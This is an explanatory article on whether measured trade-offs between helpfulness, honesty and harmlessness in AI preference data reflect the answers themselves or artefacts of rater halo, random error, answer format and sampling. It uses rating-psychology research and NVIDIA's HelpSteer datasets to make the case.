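# Are Measured Trade-offs Between Helpfulness, Honesty and Harmlessness Real, or Produced by How Raters Label?

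## What does it mean for two alignment objectives to trade off?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from large amounts of writing. That alone does not make them good assistants, so developers train them further on judgements by people, and increasingly by other language models, about which answers are better. Developers most often look for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and many researchers report that these qualities conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes helpfulness and harmlessness as often opposed. A model trained with too much weight on avoiding harm gives safe answers that ignore what the person needs, while one trained with too much weight on helping assists with harmful plans.

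Most of the evidence for reported trade-offs between alignment objectives consists of raters' judgements, or of scores for models trained on those judgements. If the answers that raters judge more helpful are also the ones they judge less harmless, the cause may be the answers themselves, but it may also be the raters, the wording of the questions, the scale, or the selection of answers the raters were shown.

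### The three objectives

Most later projects start from the definitions of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A helpful assistant asks for missing details, redirects ill-informed requests, and makes a clear attempt at the task as long as doing so isn't harmful. An honest one gives accurate information, does not misrepresent its own abilities, and expresses the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

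Labelling projects turn these objectives into questions for raters, and the questions differ. Bai's team let its crowdworkers interpret these terms as they saw fit. In one set of conversations, workers asked for assistance and picked the more "helpful and honest" of two answers. In a separate set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The two sets share no conversations, so they can't be used to compute how helpfulness and harmlessness vary together across the same answers. The data are still heavily used, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports over 28,000 monthly downloads as of October 2026.

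In *BeaverTails*, by contrast, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank the same answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. An answer counts as harmless if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Helpfulness covers quality, clarity and relevance, regardless of whether the answer is harmful.

Honesty has no settled place in these schemes. Bai and colleagues put it under helpfulness, telling workers that "lying isn't helpful", though they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking and noticed that they often preferred answers with dead web links. The grading instructions in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) put misleading content under harm instead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats honesty as a practical virtue that contributes to helpfulness and makes serious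 harms less likely. A correlation between honesty and helpfulness or harmlessness may therefore arise partly because the definition of one already includes the other. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues criticise the field for leaving all three terms vague.

### From judgements to scores

A label is one recorded judgement, and its criterion is the quality being judged. A project's instrument is everything about how it collects labels, including the wording, order, layout, scale and instructions. Some instruments collect ratings. For example, in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators gave each response one score for safety and another for helpfulness. Others collect preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for which one is better on some criterion. An AI judge is a language model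 that rates or compares responses.

Labels are expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate them. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe this as estimating a hidden scoring function that supposedly lies behind people's choices. The developer takes a language model, makes it output a single number r for each response, and adjusts it until preferred responses outscore rejected ones. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts a difference in scores into a probability:

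P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly, and often uses a reward model again to grade the result. A quirk in the labels can therefore affect both the training and the evaluation.

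Correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that summarises how two sets of scores vary together. It is positive when responses that score above average on one quality tend to score above average on the other, negative when they tend to score below average on the other, and near zero when the scores have little or no straight-line relationship. It describes only the responses that were scored, not others that could have been written.

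### Four claims under one name

*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) notes an ongoing debate over whether the three objectives inherently conflict or can improve together. The debate persists partly because "trade-off" can refer to four different claims.

One is the negative correlation just described: across a set of responses, higher labels on one criterion go with lower labels on another.

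Another is a pair conflict, in which two criteria put the same two responses in opposite orders. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails conflict in this way. In HelpSteer, a dataset that scores qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the figure was 12–18%, depending on how many criteria they counted. They then had models write new responses to the prompts behind conflicting pairs, and kept those that beat both originals on every objective. Where such a response exists, the conflict was a fact about the two originals and nothing more. (The scores came from the models' own reward estimates, so human raters might not agree that every new response won.)

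A third claim is that training raises a model's score on one objective and lowers its score on another. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which responses to label, with 1,800 labels for each method and the same training procedure afterwards. On data with helpfulness and harmlessness labels, two existing methods raised one model's harmlessness score but lowered its helpfulness score, while the paper's own method raised both. Since the objectives were the same, the loss came from how the responses were selected. Bai's team found that model size also matters. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, but larger models trained on a mixture got better at both.

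Tanwar and Atanasova report more pessimistic results. They trained 54 fairly small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the models trained on both got only about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. But the two objectives did not always conflict, since training on harmlessness data alone gave better results on helpfulness tests built around attractive but misleading answers.

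The last and strictest claim is that, for a given prompt, no possible response does best on both objectives, so gaining on one requires losing on the other. This is what people usually fear when they hear of a trade-off, and it is the hardest claim to establish. A single response that is best on both refutes it, but no number of existing labels can prove it, because a better response may not have been labeled.

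### A worked example

Suppose someone who has taken sleeping tablets for years asks an assistant how to stop, and a rater who makes no mistakes scores four answers from 1 to 4 on helpfulness and on harmlessness. In a second version, the person wants exact doses for every step. If exact doses always carry some risk when nobody has examined the patient, and an answer without them is never fully helpful, then no answer to the second request can score 4 on both.

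| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I stop? | A: gradual plan, warning signs, when to see a doctor | 4 | 4 |
| | B: clear timetable for stopping within a week, no warnings | 4 | 1 |
| | C: general remarks about cutting down slowly | 3 | 3 |
| | D: a bare refusal to give medical advice | 1 | 4 |
| How do I stop, with exact doses? | E: full schedule with doses and warnings | 4 | 3 |
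| | F: the same schedule, with the doses left to a doctor | 3 | 4 |
| | G: vague schedule with a mistake in it | 2 | 2 |
| | H: garbled advice to stop overnight | 1 | 1 |

For the first request, the average score is 3 on both qualities. Multiplying each answer's two distances from the average gives 1 for A, −2 for B, 0 for C and −2 for D, which add up to −3. The squared distances add up to 6 for both qualities, so the correlation is −3 divided by 6, or −0.5. Yet there is no strict trade-off, because A has full marks on both.

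For the second request, the same arithmetic gives +0.8 because the bad answers are bad in every way. There is still a strict trade-off between E and F, since the assistant must either give the doses or leave them out. Counting the pairs of answers that conflict would be just as misleading, because three of the six pairs conflict for the first request (B with C, B with D, C with D) and only one of six for the second.

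### When the definition decides

Some conflict follows from the meaning of the word "helpful". Ji and colleagues give the example of a request for instructions to make methamphetamine. Under their definition, a detailed, accurate recipe is both helpful and extremely harmful. Their rules place every harmless response above every harmful one in the harmlessness ranking, so the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings must conflict when the recipe is paired with a bare refusal, however careful the annotators are. BeaverTails takes its prompts from attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the 53.83% that Li's team counted must include many conflicts of this kind.

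Other definitions give a different result. Askell et al. define helpfulness with a proviso, under which an assistant that declines to give the recipe has not failed to help. Dahlgren Lindström et al. object that equating helpfulness with not being evasive reduces it to following requests as stated, and leaves out the help an assistant can give by questioning the request.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method at OpenAI that uses a broader definition of helpfulness. The reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, and an answer can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by giving a well-reasoned refusal with useful alternatives. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse or comply, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the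 older model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one more helpful in 30%. On prompts with malicious intent, an automated grader's helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This scale was applied only to answers already graded safe, and it gives hard refusals the lowest mark but credits safety education and appropriate alternatives. A scale that rewarded only compliance would have shown little of the gain.

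Redefining the objectives cannot remove every conflict, though. Askell and colleagues separate conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people. If harm is never in a person's interest, and withholding a benefit always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness towards that person are the same thing, and any conflict between them is superficial. The sleeping-tablet case is an example, because the question is how to weigh one patient's needs. When someone wants a bomb to use on others, the conflict remains, because the victims have interests of their own however we define what is good for the user. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, likewise describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm.

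The narrow definition still has an advantage, since separate questions produce more consistent labels. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when a single question combined them. But separate questions also guarantee some disagreement between the criteria whenever the request itself is harmful.

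### What can distort a correlation between labels

Even with the definitions fixed, the correlation between two qualities in the labels can differ from their true covariation, which is their correlation in the responses themselves. Halo is the part of a correlation that comes from the rater's overall impression, or from one salient feature such as polished writing, and it pushes the correlation up. Random error pulls the correlation toward zero, which is called attenuation. Such error is common, since the agreement rates above are not far from the 50% expected by chance on a two-way choice. The answer format can force the rating on one criterion down when the rating on another goes up. The choice of prompts and responses can also produce a selection effect. For example, dropping the two worst answers to the second request above changes the correlation from +0.8 to −1. Several of these distortions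 can act on the same data, so a correlation near zero may reflect a real conflict offset by a large amount of halo.

| Distortion | How it arises | Effect on the correlation | Consequence for an apparent trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | One impression colours the ratings on several criteria | Pushes it up | Can hide a real one |
| Random error | Raters slip or guess independently on each criterion | Pulls it toward zero | Makes conflict and agreement both look weaker |
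| Forced choice | The format makes criteria compete for the rater's answer | Pushes it down | Can create one |
| Some kinds of sampling | For example, the dataset leaves out responses that are poor on both criteria | Pushes it down | Can create one |

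## How does an overall impression distort separate ratings?

Psychologists have studied halo for more than a century, mostly in ratings of people. Edward Thorndike named it in a 1920 paper, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after examining the scores that army officers gave their men. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated +0.58 with leadership, +0.64 with character and +0.51 with physique, according to the 1926 textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*. Eight judges also rated the same men for general ability as an officer and for flying, a highly specialised skill, and the two ratings correlated +0.67 on average.

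Thorndike complained that such correlations were "too high and too even". The evenness is perhaps more suspicious, because intelligence should have much less to do with physique than with leadership, yet the judge's two correlations differ by only 0.07. For three other raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character, which is also nearly even. A rater who lets one general feeling about a man influence every score would produce this pattern. But Thorndike had no independent measure of the cadets, so his case rested on what he thought the correlations should have been.

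### The warm and the cold instructor

*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) points out that correlations between ratings of different traits don't show that a halo effect exists. People with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. Raters may also have standards for different traits that happen to favour the same people. In the paper's example, a football player admires brawn and heartiness in other men, while a drama student admires lean looks and wit. If brawn tends to go with heartiness and leanness with wit, both raters' scores for looks and likability will correlate, even though neither rater let one judgement influence the other.

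Nisbett and Wilson varied the overall impression an instructor made and kept the rest the same. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. Half the students saw him act warmly, welcoming discussion and setting work that students enjoyed. The other half saw him act coldly, allowing little discussion and giving weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

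Average liking on an eight-point scale was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, and an overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. Differences this large would occur by chance less than once in several thousand experiments.

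The instructor might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students, who gave his appearance and mannerisms almost the same ratings in each. What he said had apparently changed how people saw his face. The silent films could not test his accent, which may have been softer in the warm version. When raters label answers, an overall impression may also have less influence on whether they find a factual error, because that is not a matter of taste in the way that a face's appeal is.

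Most of the students who were asked whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings said that it had not. Students who had seen the cold version believed that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had lowered their ratings of those traits. One woman insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". Asking raters whether they judged each criterion separately is therefore of little use to a labelling project, because they can sincerely say yes and be wrong.

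### Where the shared part comes from

Halo can arise in more than one way. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, summarise three accounts that Fisicaro and Lance set out in 1990:

- **General impression.** The rater forms an overall opinion of the answer, and this opinion moves the score on every criterion.
- **One salient quality.** A single feature stands out, such as legible handwriting in an exam or fluent prose in a chatbot's answer, and the rater's view of it spreads to the other criteria.
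- **Failure to tell the criteria apart.** The rater is tired, or does not know the guidelines well, and treats two criteria as though they meant the same thing.

These accounts lead to different predictions. If the general impression is responsible, the surplus correlation should disappear among answers that the rater likes equally well. If one salient quality is responsible, the correlation should disappear among answers equal on that quality. If the rater cannot tell harmlessness from helpfulness, most of the correlation would remain in both comparisons, but better definitions and training might reduce it.

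Charles Lance and colleagues first compared the accounts as causal models of the same ratings, and the general-impression model explained the halo best. In *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) tested whether this result depended on the setting by trying to create conditions that would favour each account in turn. They found general-impression halo even in the conditions designed to favour the other accounts. They concluded that halo is a single phenomenon, the influence of a general impression on ratings of specific qualities.

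The distinction between these accounts may be too neat for labels on AI responses. A salient feature can shape the general impression, so ratings from someone won over by fluent prose fit two of the accounts at once. Some failures to separate the criteria also come from the instructions, as when Bai and colleagues treated honesty as part of helpfulness.

*Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that halo is not a stable habit of the rater. In this laboratory study, halo was moderately stable when raters judged the same people in the same recorded performances. When the people stayed the same but their behaviour changed, the stability coefficient averaged 0.20, and when both changed it was 0.18. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that raters kept exactly the same order, from most halo to least.) A labeller who shows strong halo on one batch of answers may show little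 on the next, so a project cannot rely on testing its raters once and dropping the worst.

### True covariation looks the same

A high correlation between ratings can also reflect a real link between the qualities being rated. Research on job performance has repeatedly found that people who do well on one part of a job tend to do well on the others. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, accept that there is no agreement on what this common element is, but maintain that individual raters' halo alone does not explain it. Intelligence and conscientiousness are obvious candidates because they help with most tasks, as Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010) observe in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*. Similarly, a more capable AI model may write answers that are both more accurate and more careful about risk.

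Much of the literature calls this real correlation "true halo" and the raters' contribution "illusory halo". "True covariation" is a clearer name for the first, because it would exist even if nobody rated anything. Both raise the correlation between ratings, so you can't tell from the correlation alone how much each contributes. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, a review of how consumers rate products, likewise says that some correlation between beliefs is to be expected without any halo, but that it is hard to say how much.

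### A simple model of a rating

Some algebra shows how the two combine. Suppose that a rater's score on each criterion is a sum of three parts:

rating = true quality + overall impression + random error

The rater adds the same impression to both ratings of an answer, while the errors on the two criteria are independent. Assume also that the impression is unrelated to the true qualities, as when a rater simply enjoys a chatty tone. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. Let each true quality have a variance of 1, and write ρ for the true correlation between them, h for the variance of the impression and e for the variance of each error. Then

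observed correlation = (ρ + h) / (1 + h + e)

In the formula for the correlation between two ratings, the overall impression appears in the numerator because both ratings share it. The errors differ between the ratings, so they appear only in the denominator and can only pull the correlation toward zero.

Suppose two qualities do conflict, with a true correlation of −0.3 and a variance of 1 each. The overall impression and each rating's error both have a variance of 0.5. The covariance of the two ratings is then −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the variance of each rating is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The observed correlation is 0.2 / 2 = +0.10, so the real trade-off appears as a weak positive relationship.

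Random error alone would have weakened the correlation to −0.3 / 1.5 = −0.2 but left it negative. The correlation turns positive once the variance of the impression exceeds 0.3, so an impression that varies much less than the qualities themselves can still hide the conflict.

The formula also makes plain why a high correlation settles nothing. With the error variance kept at 0.5, each of these situations gives the same observed figure:

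| True correlation | Variance of the impression | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.75 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

To tell these rows apart, researchers need a different kind of data rather than more of the same kind. They could use a different rater for each criterion or run an experiment that changes the impression, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

Adding halo to true covariation is reasonable only if the amount of halo doesn't depend on how strongly the qualities really go together. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, Solomonson and Lance (1997) found no such dependence in performance ratings, either for individual raters or for groups. This gives some support to the additive model, although performance ratings are very different from labels on text.

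A similar distortion affects preference pairs. A rater who likes answer A better overall will lean toward A when asked which answer is more helpful, and again when asked which is less harmful. The two labels then agree more often than the answers warrant, so the dataset contains too few pairs in which one answer is labeled more helpful and the other less harmful.

### How large is halo in job ratings?

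The best estimates of the size of this halo effect come from ratings of employees. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies of correlations between different aspects of performance. They estimated that halo inflated the correlations by 33% when a supervisor gave both ratings and by 63% when a colleague did. If those percentages applied to every correlation, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.67 in a supervisor's ratings and 0.82 in a colleague's.

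Halo did not account for everything, though. After Viswesvaran and colleagues had allowed for it and for three other sources of measurement error, a general factor, meaning one underlying dimension from good worker to bad, still explained 60% of the variance. Their results give some support to each side. Raters do exaggerate how well the parts of a job go together, and the parts go together anyway. (An inflation given in percent makes sense only for qualities that are positively related to begin with. For qualities that conflict, the additive formula is the better guide.)

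Another way to measure the rater's share of the variance in ratings is to have several people rate the same person. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used two data sets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Scullen and colleagues then divided the variance of the ratings by source.

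| Source of variance | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance, general and specific | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The small remainder came from effects shared by bosses or by subordinates. An earlier analysis by Mount and colleagues, which Hoffman and colleagues cite, put the individual rater's share even higher, at 72%. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024), which also draws on newer work, puts the share for the person being rated at 20–30%.

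In the model, these proportions can make two conflicting aspects of performance look positively correlated. Suppose the true correlation between them is −0.3, and count only the individual rater's part as shared between the two ratings. With the first set of proportions, the observed correlation would be 0.62 − 0.3 × 0.21, or about +0.56. With the second, it would be about +0.46.

It would be wrong to call all of the individual rater's share halo. In statistical terms it is whatever makes one person's ratings rise and fall together without matching anyone else's. Some of it is leniency. When each manager has a different boss, a boss who gives everybody high marks looks just like a boss with an unusually good opinion of that one manager. (Leniency matters for labels too, because pooling generous and strict raters makes all the criteria correlate.)

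Some of this apparent distortion may not be error. Hoffman and colleagues argue that raters at the same level of an organisation share a perspective, because a boss and a subordinate see different sides of a manager's work. An earlier review they cite found an average correlation of 0.40 between raters at the same level and 0.22 between raters at different levels. When they reanalysed two large sets of ratings with a model that allowed for shared perspectives, those perspectives explained much more of the variance than earlier work had suggested, and general performance explained much less. Two people labelling a chatbot's answer see the same text, so this argument applies less to them, although they may still care about different things in it.

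Raters can agree because they share a bias. Foster and colleagues note that if supervisors share a prejudice against some group, its effect will appear in the statistics as a property of the people being rated. Eckes and Jin describe a similar "common" halo, in which the same feature sways every rater in the same direction. If confident, well-formatted answers impress nearly all labellers, an analysis that treats agreement as truth will count this shared bias as a quality of the answers. Giving each criterion to a different person would not remove the bias.

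Judgements of colleagues may be a poor guide to judgements of text by strangers. Eckes and Jin's data are a closer match, since they come from trained and monitored specialists marking essays in a German language exam. In the first of two data sets, 18 raters marked 307 candidates on three criteria. Only one rater showed possible signs of halo, and that estimate was too uncertain to rely on. In the second, 12 raters marked 206 candidates on nine criteria, and three of the raters showed clear signs of halo. Allowing for halo changed a candidate's place in the ranking by about one position on average.

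This is encouraging for anyone who can afford specialists, but the evidence has limits. The raters marked only 19 to 68 essays each, and most of the criteria were about equally hard to do well on, which makes halo difficult to detect. Eckes and Jin's statistical model also defines halo narrowly, classing people as halo raters if they treat every criterion as equally hard. It would probably miss someone who is always stricter on grammar than on structure but adds half a point on both to any essay with a charming opening.

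### Is halo always harmful?

In 1993, Kevin Murphy and colleagues reviewed the evidence on halo in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* and concluded that every major element of the usual view was wrong or problematic. That view, held through most of the twentieth century, was that halo is a common error that inflates correlations and does damage. The review found that researchers could not separate halo from true covariation, and that the consequences of halo were often unclear. It therefore proposed a moratorium on using halo indices, such as the average correlation between criteria, as outcome measures in applied research. Tallarigo's earlier laboratory study, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations*, is consistent with this. It found that measures of rater "error" did not always work as measures of inaccuracy.

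They also argue that halo can make ratings more accurate. Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022), in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, explain that letting the overall impression influence the specific ratings adds information if that impression is a good preview of the specific qualities. Their study of 196 applicants to a medical school in Hamburg offers a little support. Raters recorded a first impression within 30 seconds of an applicant entering, then scored a five-minute task. The two scores correlated 0.49. Both weakly predicted how well the admitted students did in exams on communicating with patients eighteen months later, and neither improved on the prediction from the other.

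An impression can also mislead. Klusmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Talamas and colleagues in which people judged photographs of students. They expected attractive students to be more intelligent and get better marks, but attractiveness was unrelated to the students' actual marks. How conscientious a student looked was somewhat related to their marks, and more strongly so once the researchers controlled for attractiveness.

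Whether Murphy's defence works depends on how the rated qualities are correlated. If a rater perceives each of two qualities with random error whose variance equals the quality's own, and scores them separately, the scores correlate 0.71 with the truth. A second rater perceives the same things but gives both qualities the average of the two, which is the most extreme form of halo. If the true correlation between the qualities is 0.8, the second rater's scores are more accurate, correlating 0.76 with the truth, because averaging cancels some of the error and the qualities usually agree. If the true correlation is −0.3, the second rater's accuracy falls to 0.38.

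So halo can make individual scores more accurate when the qualities go together, and it does the most damage when they conflict. Even in the favourable case, the second rater's two scores are identical and so correlate perfectly, when the true correlation is 0.8. Those scores might be good enough for a company deciding which employee to promote, but they can't show whether helpfulness and harmlessness trade off, because that question is about the correlation itself.

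Murphy and colleagues also held that in most field settings it is impossible to tell halo apart from a true correlation between the qualities being rated. Eckes and Jin reply that this is no longer generally true, because models like theirs can estimate each rater's halo from ordinary rating data. Their model defines halo narrowly, so this only partly answers the objection. Murphy's warning about halo indices still applies to labels on AI responses, where a high correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores is not evidence that the labellers did a bad job.

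### Can an impression create a conflict?

In the formula above, h is a variance and can't be negative, so the impression can only add to the covariance. Halo of this kind can therefore hide a trade-off, but however strong it is, it cannot by itself make the observed correlation negative when the true one is zero or positive.

A negative correlation between ratings therefore deserves more weight than its size suggests, provided that the answer format and the choice of examples did not create it. Suppose the labels show a correlation of −0.1, and the impression and each error have a variance of 0.5 as before. The observed covariance is then −0.2. Subtracting the 0.5 contributed by the impression leaves −0.7, which would be a severe conflict in the answers even though it seemed negligible in the labels.

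This conclusion holds if the overall impression is unrelated to the two qualities or improves with both, but not if it gets worse as one of them rises. For example, if raters dislike caution, each extra point of true harmlessness might lower their overall opinion of an answer by half a point. Their harmlessness scores would then rise only half as fast as true harmlessness, and their helpfulness scores would fall as it rose. Even if the two qualities were unrelated in the answers, the ratings would have a correlation of about −0.45 before any random error, so irritation with refusals could look like a trade-off.

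The other exception is contrast, in which the rater exaggerates the difference between criteria, perhaps because two scales side by side seem to require different answers. If a response deserves 4 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, the rater might give 4.5 and 2.5, which keeps the average but doubles the gap. If the rater doubles the gap for every response, a true correlation of +0.5 becomes −0.14.

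In several studies of performance ratings, researchers found that the correlations between ratings were lower than the true correlations, and called this "negative halo". Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, explained the result by rater inaccuracy. Inaccuracy lowers correlations, so the observed correlation can fall below the true one even when ordinary positive halo is present. In the formula, a true correlation of 0.8, an impression variance of 0.2 and an error variance of 1 give an observed correlation of only 0.45. Lance and colleagues reanalysed data from two of the studies and found support for this explanation. They suggested that positive halo may be more widespread than researchers had thought.

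## How closely do published labels for different objectives move together?

NVIDIA has published two datasets in which people scored AI responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 American contractors scored 37,120 responses, with one contractor giving all five scores for each response. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each response, each on all five criteria.

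| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters (counted, not rated) | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Thorndike distrusted his officers' ratings because the correlations were all high and nearly equal. The correlations here are far from equal, so the raters were not just giving one score five times. Complexity and verbosity are a weak test for halo, though, because a higher score on either is neither better nor worse, so a rater who likes an answer has no reason to call it wordier. Verbosity labels also correlate with helpfulness about as strongly as character count does, which leaves little for halo to explain. Halo is more likely between criteria where a higher score is always better, and correctness is the clearest candidate.

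### Did raters answer one question twice?

The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 could reflect a real connection rather than the way raters label. A wrong answer rarely helps anyone, so correctness may be most of what makes an answer helpful. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation, arguing that nearly all the responses were coherent, so factual accuracy decided which ones were useful.

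Another possible explanation lies in the rating guidelines, under which correctness and helpfulness both measure whether the assistant did what the user asked. In HelpSteer, whose guidelines HelpSteer2 largely reused, a correct response contains no factual mistakes and also "covers everything required in the instruction". A response that does not attempt the task scores 0 for correctness. Helpfulness measures how well the response matches what the user wanted.

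One of the examples used to teach contractors the rating scales shows the overlap. The prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one response just copies the passage's first sentence. The copied sentence is accurate according to the passage, but the example's labels give the response 1 for correctness, 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence. The other two responses get 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. Contractors therefore learned to rate coherence separately from helpfulness, but saw correctness and helpfulness scores rise and fall together.

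If a user asks for a figure the assistant doesn't know and the assistant says so, the answer is honest but not very helpful. Such a case could reveal a trade-off, but under these guidelines the answer would probably score near the bottom on both scales, which would raise the correlation.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough comparison for the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness. Annotators scored two responses and then chose the better one overall, and their preferences correlated 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. So two questions about overall quality agreed slightly less closely than helpfulness and correctness did. The comparison isn't exact, because a difference between two scores contains more random error than either score alone. In the same paper, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness scores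 scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better response, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five criteria.

Rater agreement gives some idea of how much individual raters contribute to the correlation between labels. NVIDIA measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and behaves much like a correlation between two people's scores. In the initial collection for HelpSteer2, it was about 0.47 for both helpfulness and correctness. HelpSteer has no comparable figure because it had one rater per response. If its contractors agreed about equally well, a contractor's helpfulness score matched the same person's correctness score (0.85) much better than it matched another contractor's helpfulness score (0.47). Judgements that raters share could then account for at most 0.47 of the 0.85, and at least 0.38 would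 have to come from the individual rater.

Halo and leniency probably each explain some of that 0.38, but part of it may come from contractors' factual mistakes. A contractor who believes a true claim is false will mark the answer down on both criteria, which is reasonable given that belief.

Individual raters' quirks explain much less of the correlation in HelpSteer2. NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations, kept the three ratings of each response that agreed best, and averaged them. Agreement between two raters was then 0.79, which means individual quirks make up only about 8% of the variance in an average of three ratings. Even if those quirks carried over perfectly from one criterion to the other, they would add only 0.08 to the correlation. The part of the ratings that raters share would still have to correlate at about 0.94 to produce the published figure. Discarding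 the ratings that disagreed inflates the 0.79, but repeating the calculation with the initial agreement of 0.47 still gives a shared correlation of 0.92.

The cause must therefore affect raters in the same way. Accurate answers may really be more helpful, the definitions may overlap, or the same polished prose may impress every rater. The guidelines make some overlap certain, but they do not show how large it is.

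One experiment suggests that the helpfulness and correctness labels in HelpSteer were not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on the dataset's labels, then left out one criterion at a time. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 0.561 to 0.575 without the helpfulness labels and fell to 0.547 without the correctness labels. If both sets of labels had carried the same information, dropping either should have had about the same effect. However, the differences are small and could be due to chance.

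The 0.94 figure is good evidence for the unsurprising claim that answers which do the task properly are helpful. It does little to show that honesty and helpfulness agree, because the guidelines count some honest answers as incorrect.

### Why the correlations changed between versions

The rise from 0.85 to 0.94 is hard to attribute to raters or to better AI models, because NVIDIA changed the prompts, the responses and the rating process at the same time. HelpSteer's prompts were mostly business tasks, often with a long text to summarise or rewrite, and one model wrote all the responses. HelpSteer2 took over 95% of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and its responses came from several generations of models and a few people. It had about 1,000 raters instead of 200, and they scored two responses to each prompt one after the other. NVIDIA also clarified the guidelines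 for difficult cases during collection.

The published standard deviation of the helpfulness scores, a measure of their spread, grew from 0.98 to 1.27, and that of the correctness scores grew almost equally. When scores spread out more, the same amount of scatter around the trend weakens a correlation less. If the scatter had stayed as it was in HelpSteer, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.92. The wider spread could therefore explain most of the increase without any change in how raters relate correctness to helpfulness.

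Wang and colleagues call coherence a much weaker predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, and attribute this to most responses now being coherent. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation. Although the correlation fell, the difference in helpfulness associated with a one-point difference in coherence rose from 0.81 points in HelpSteer to 0.97 points in HelpSteer2.

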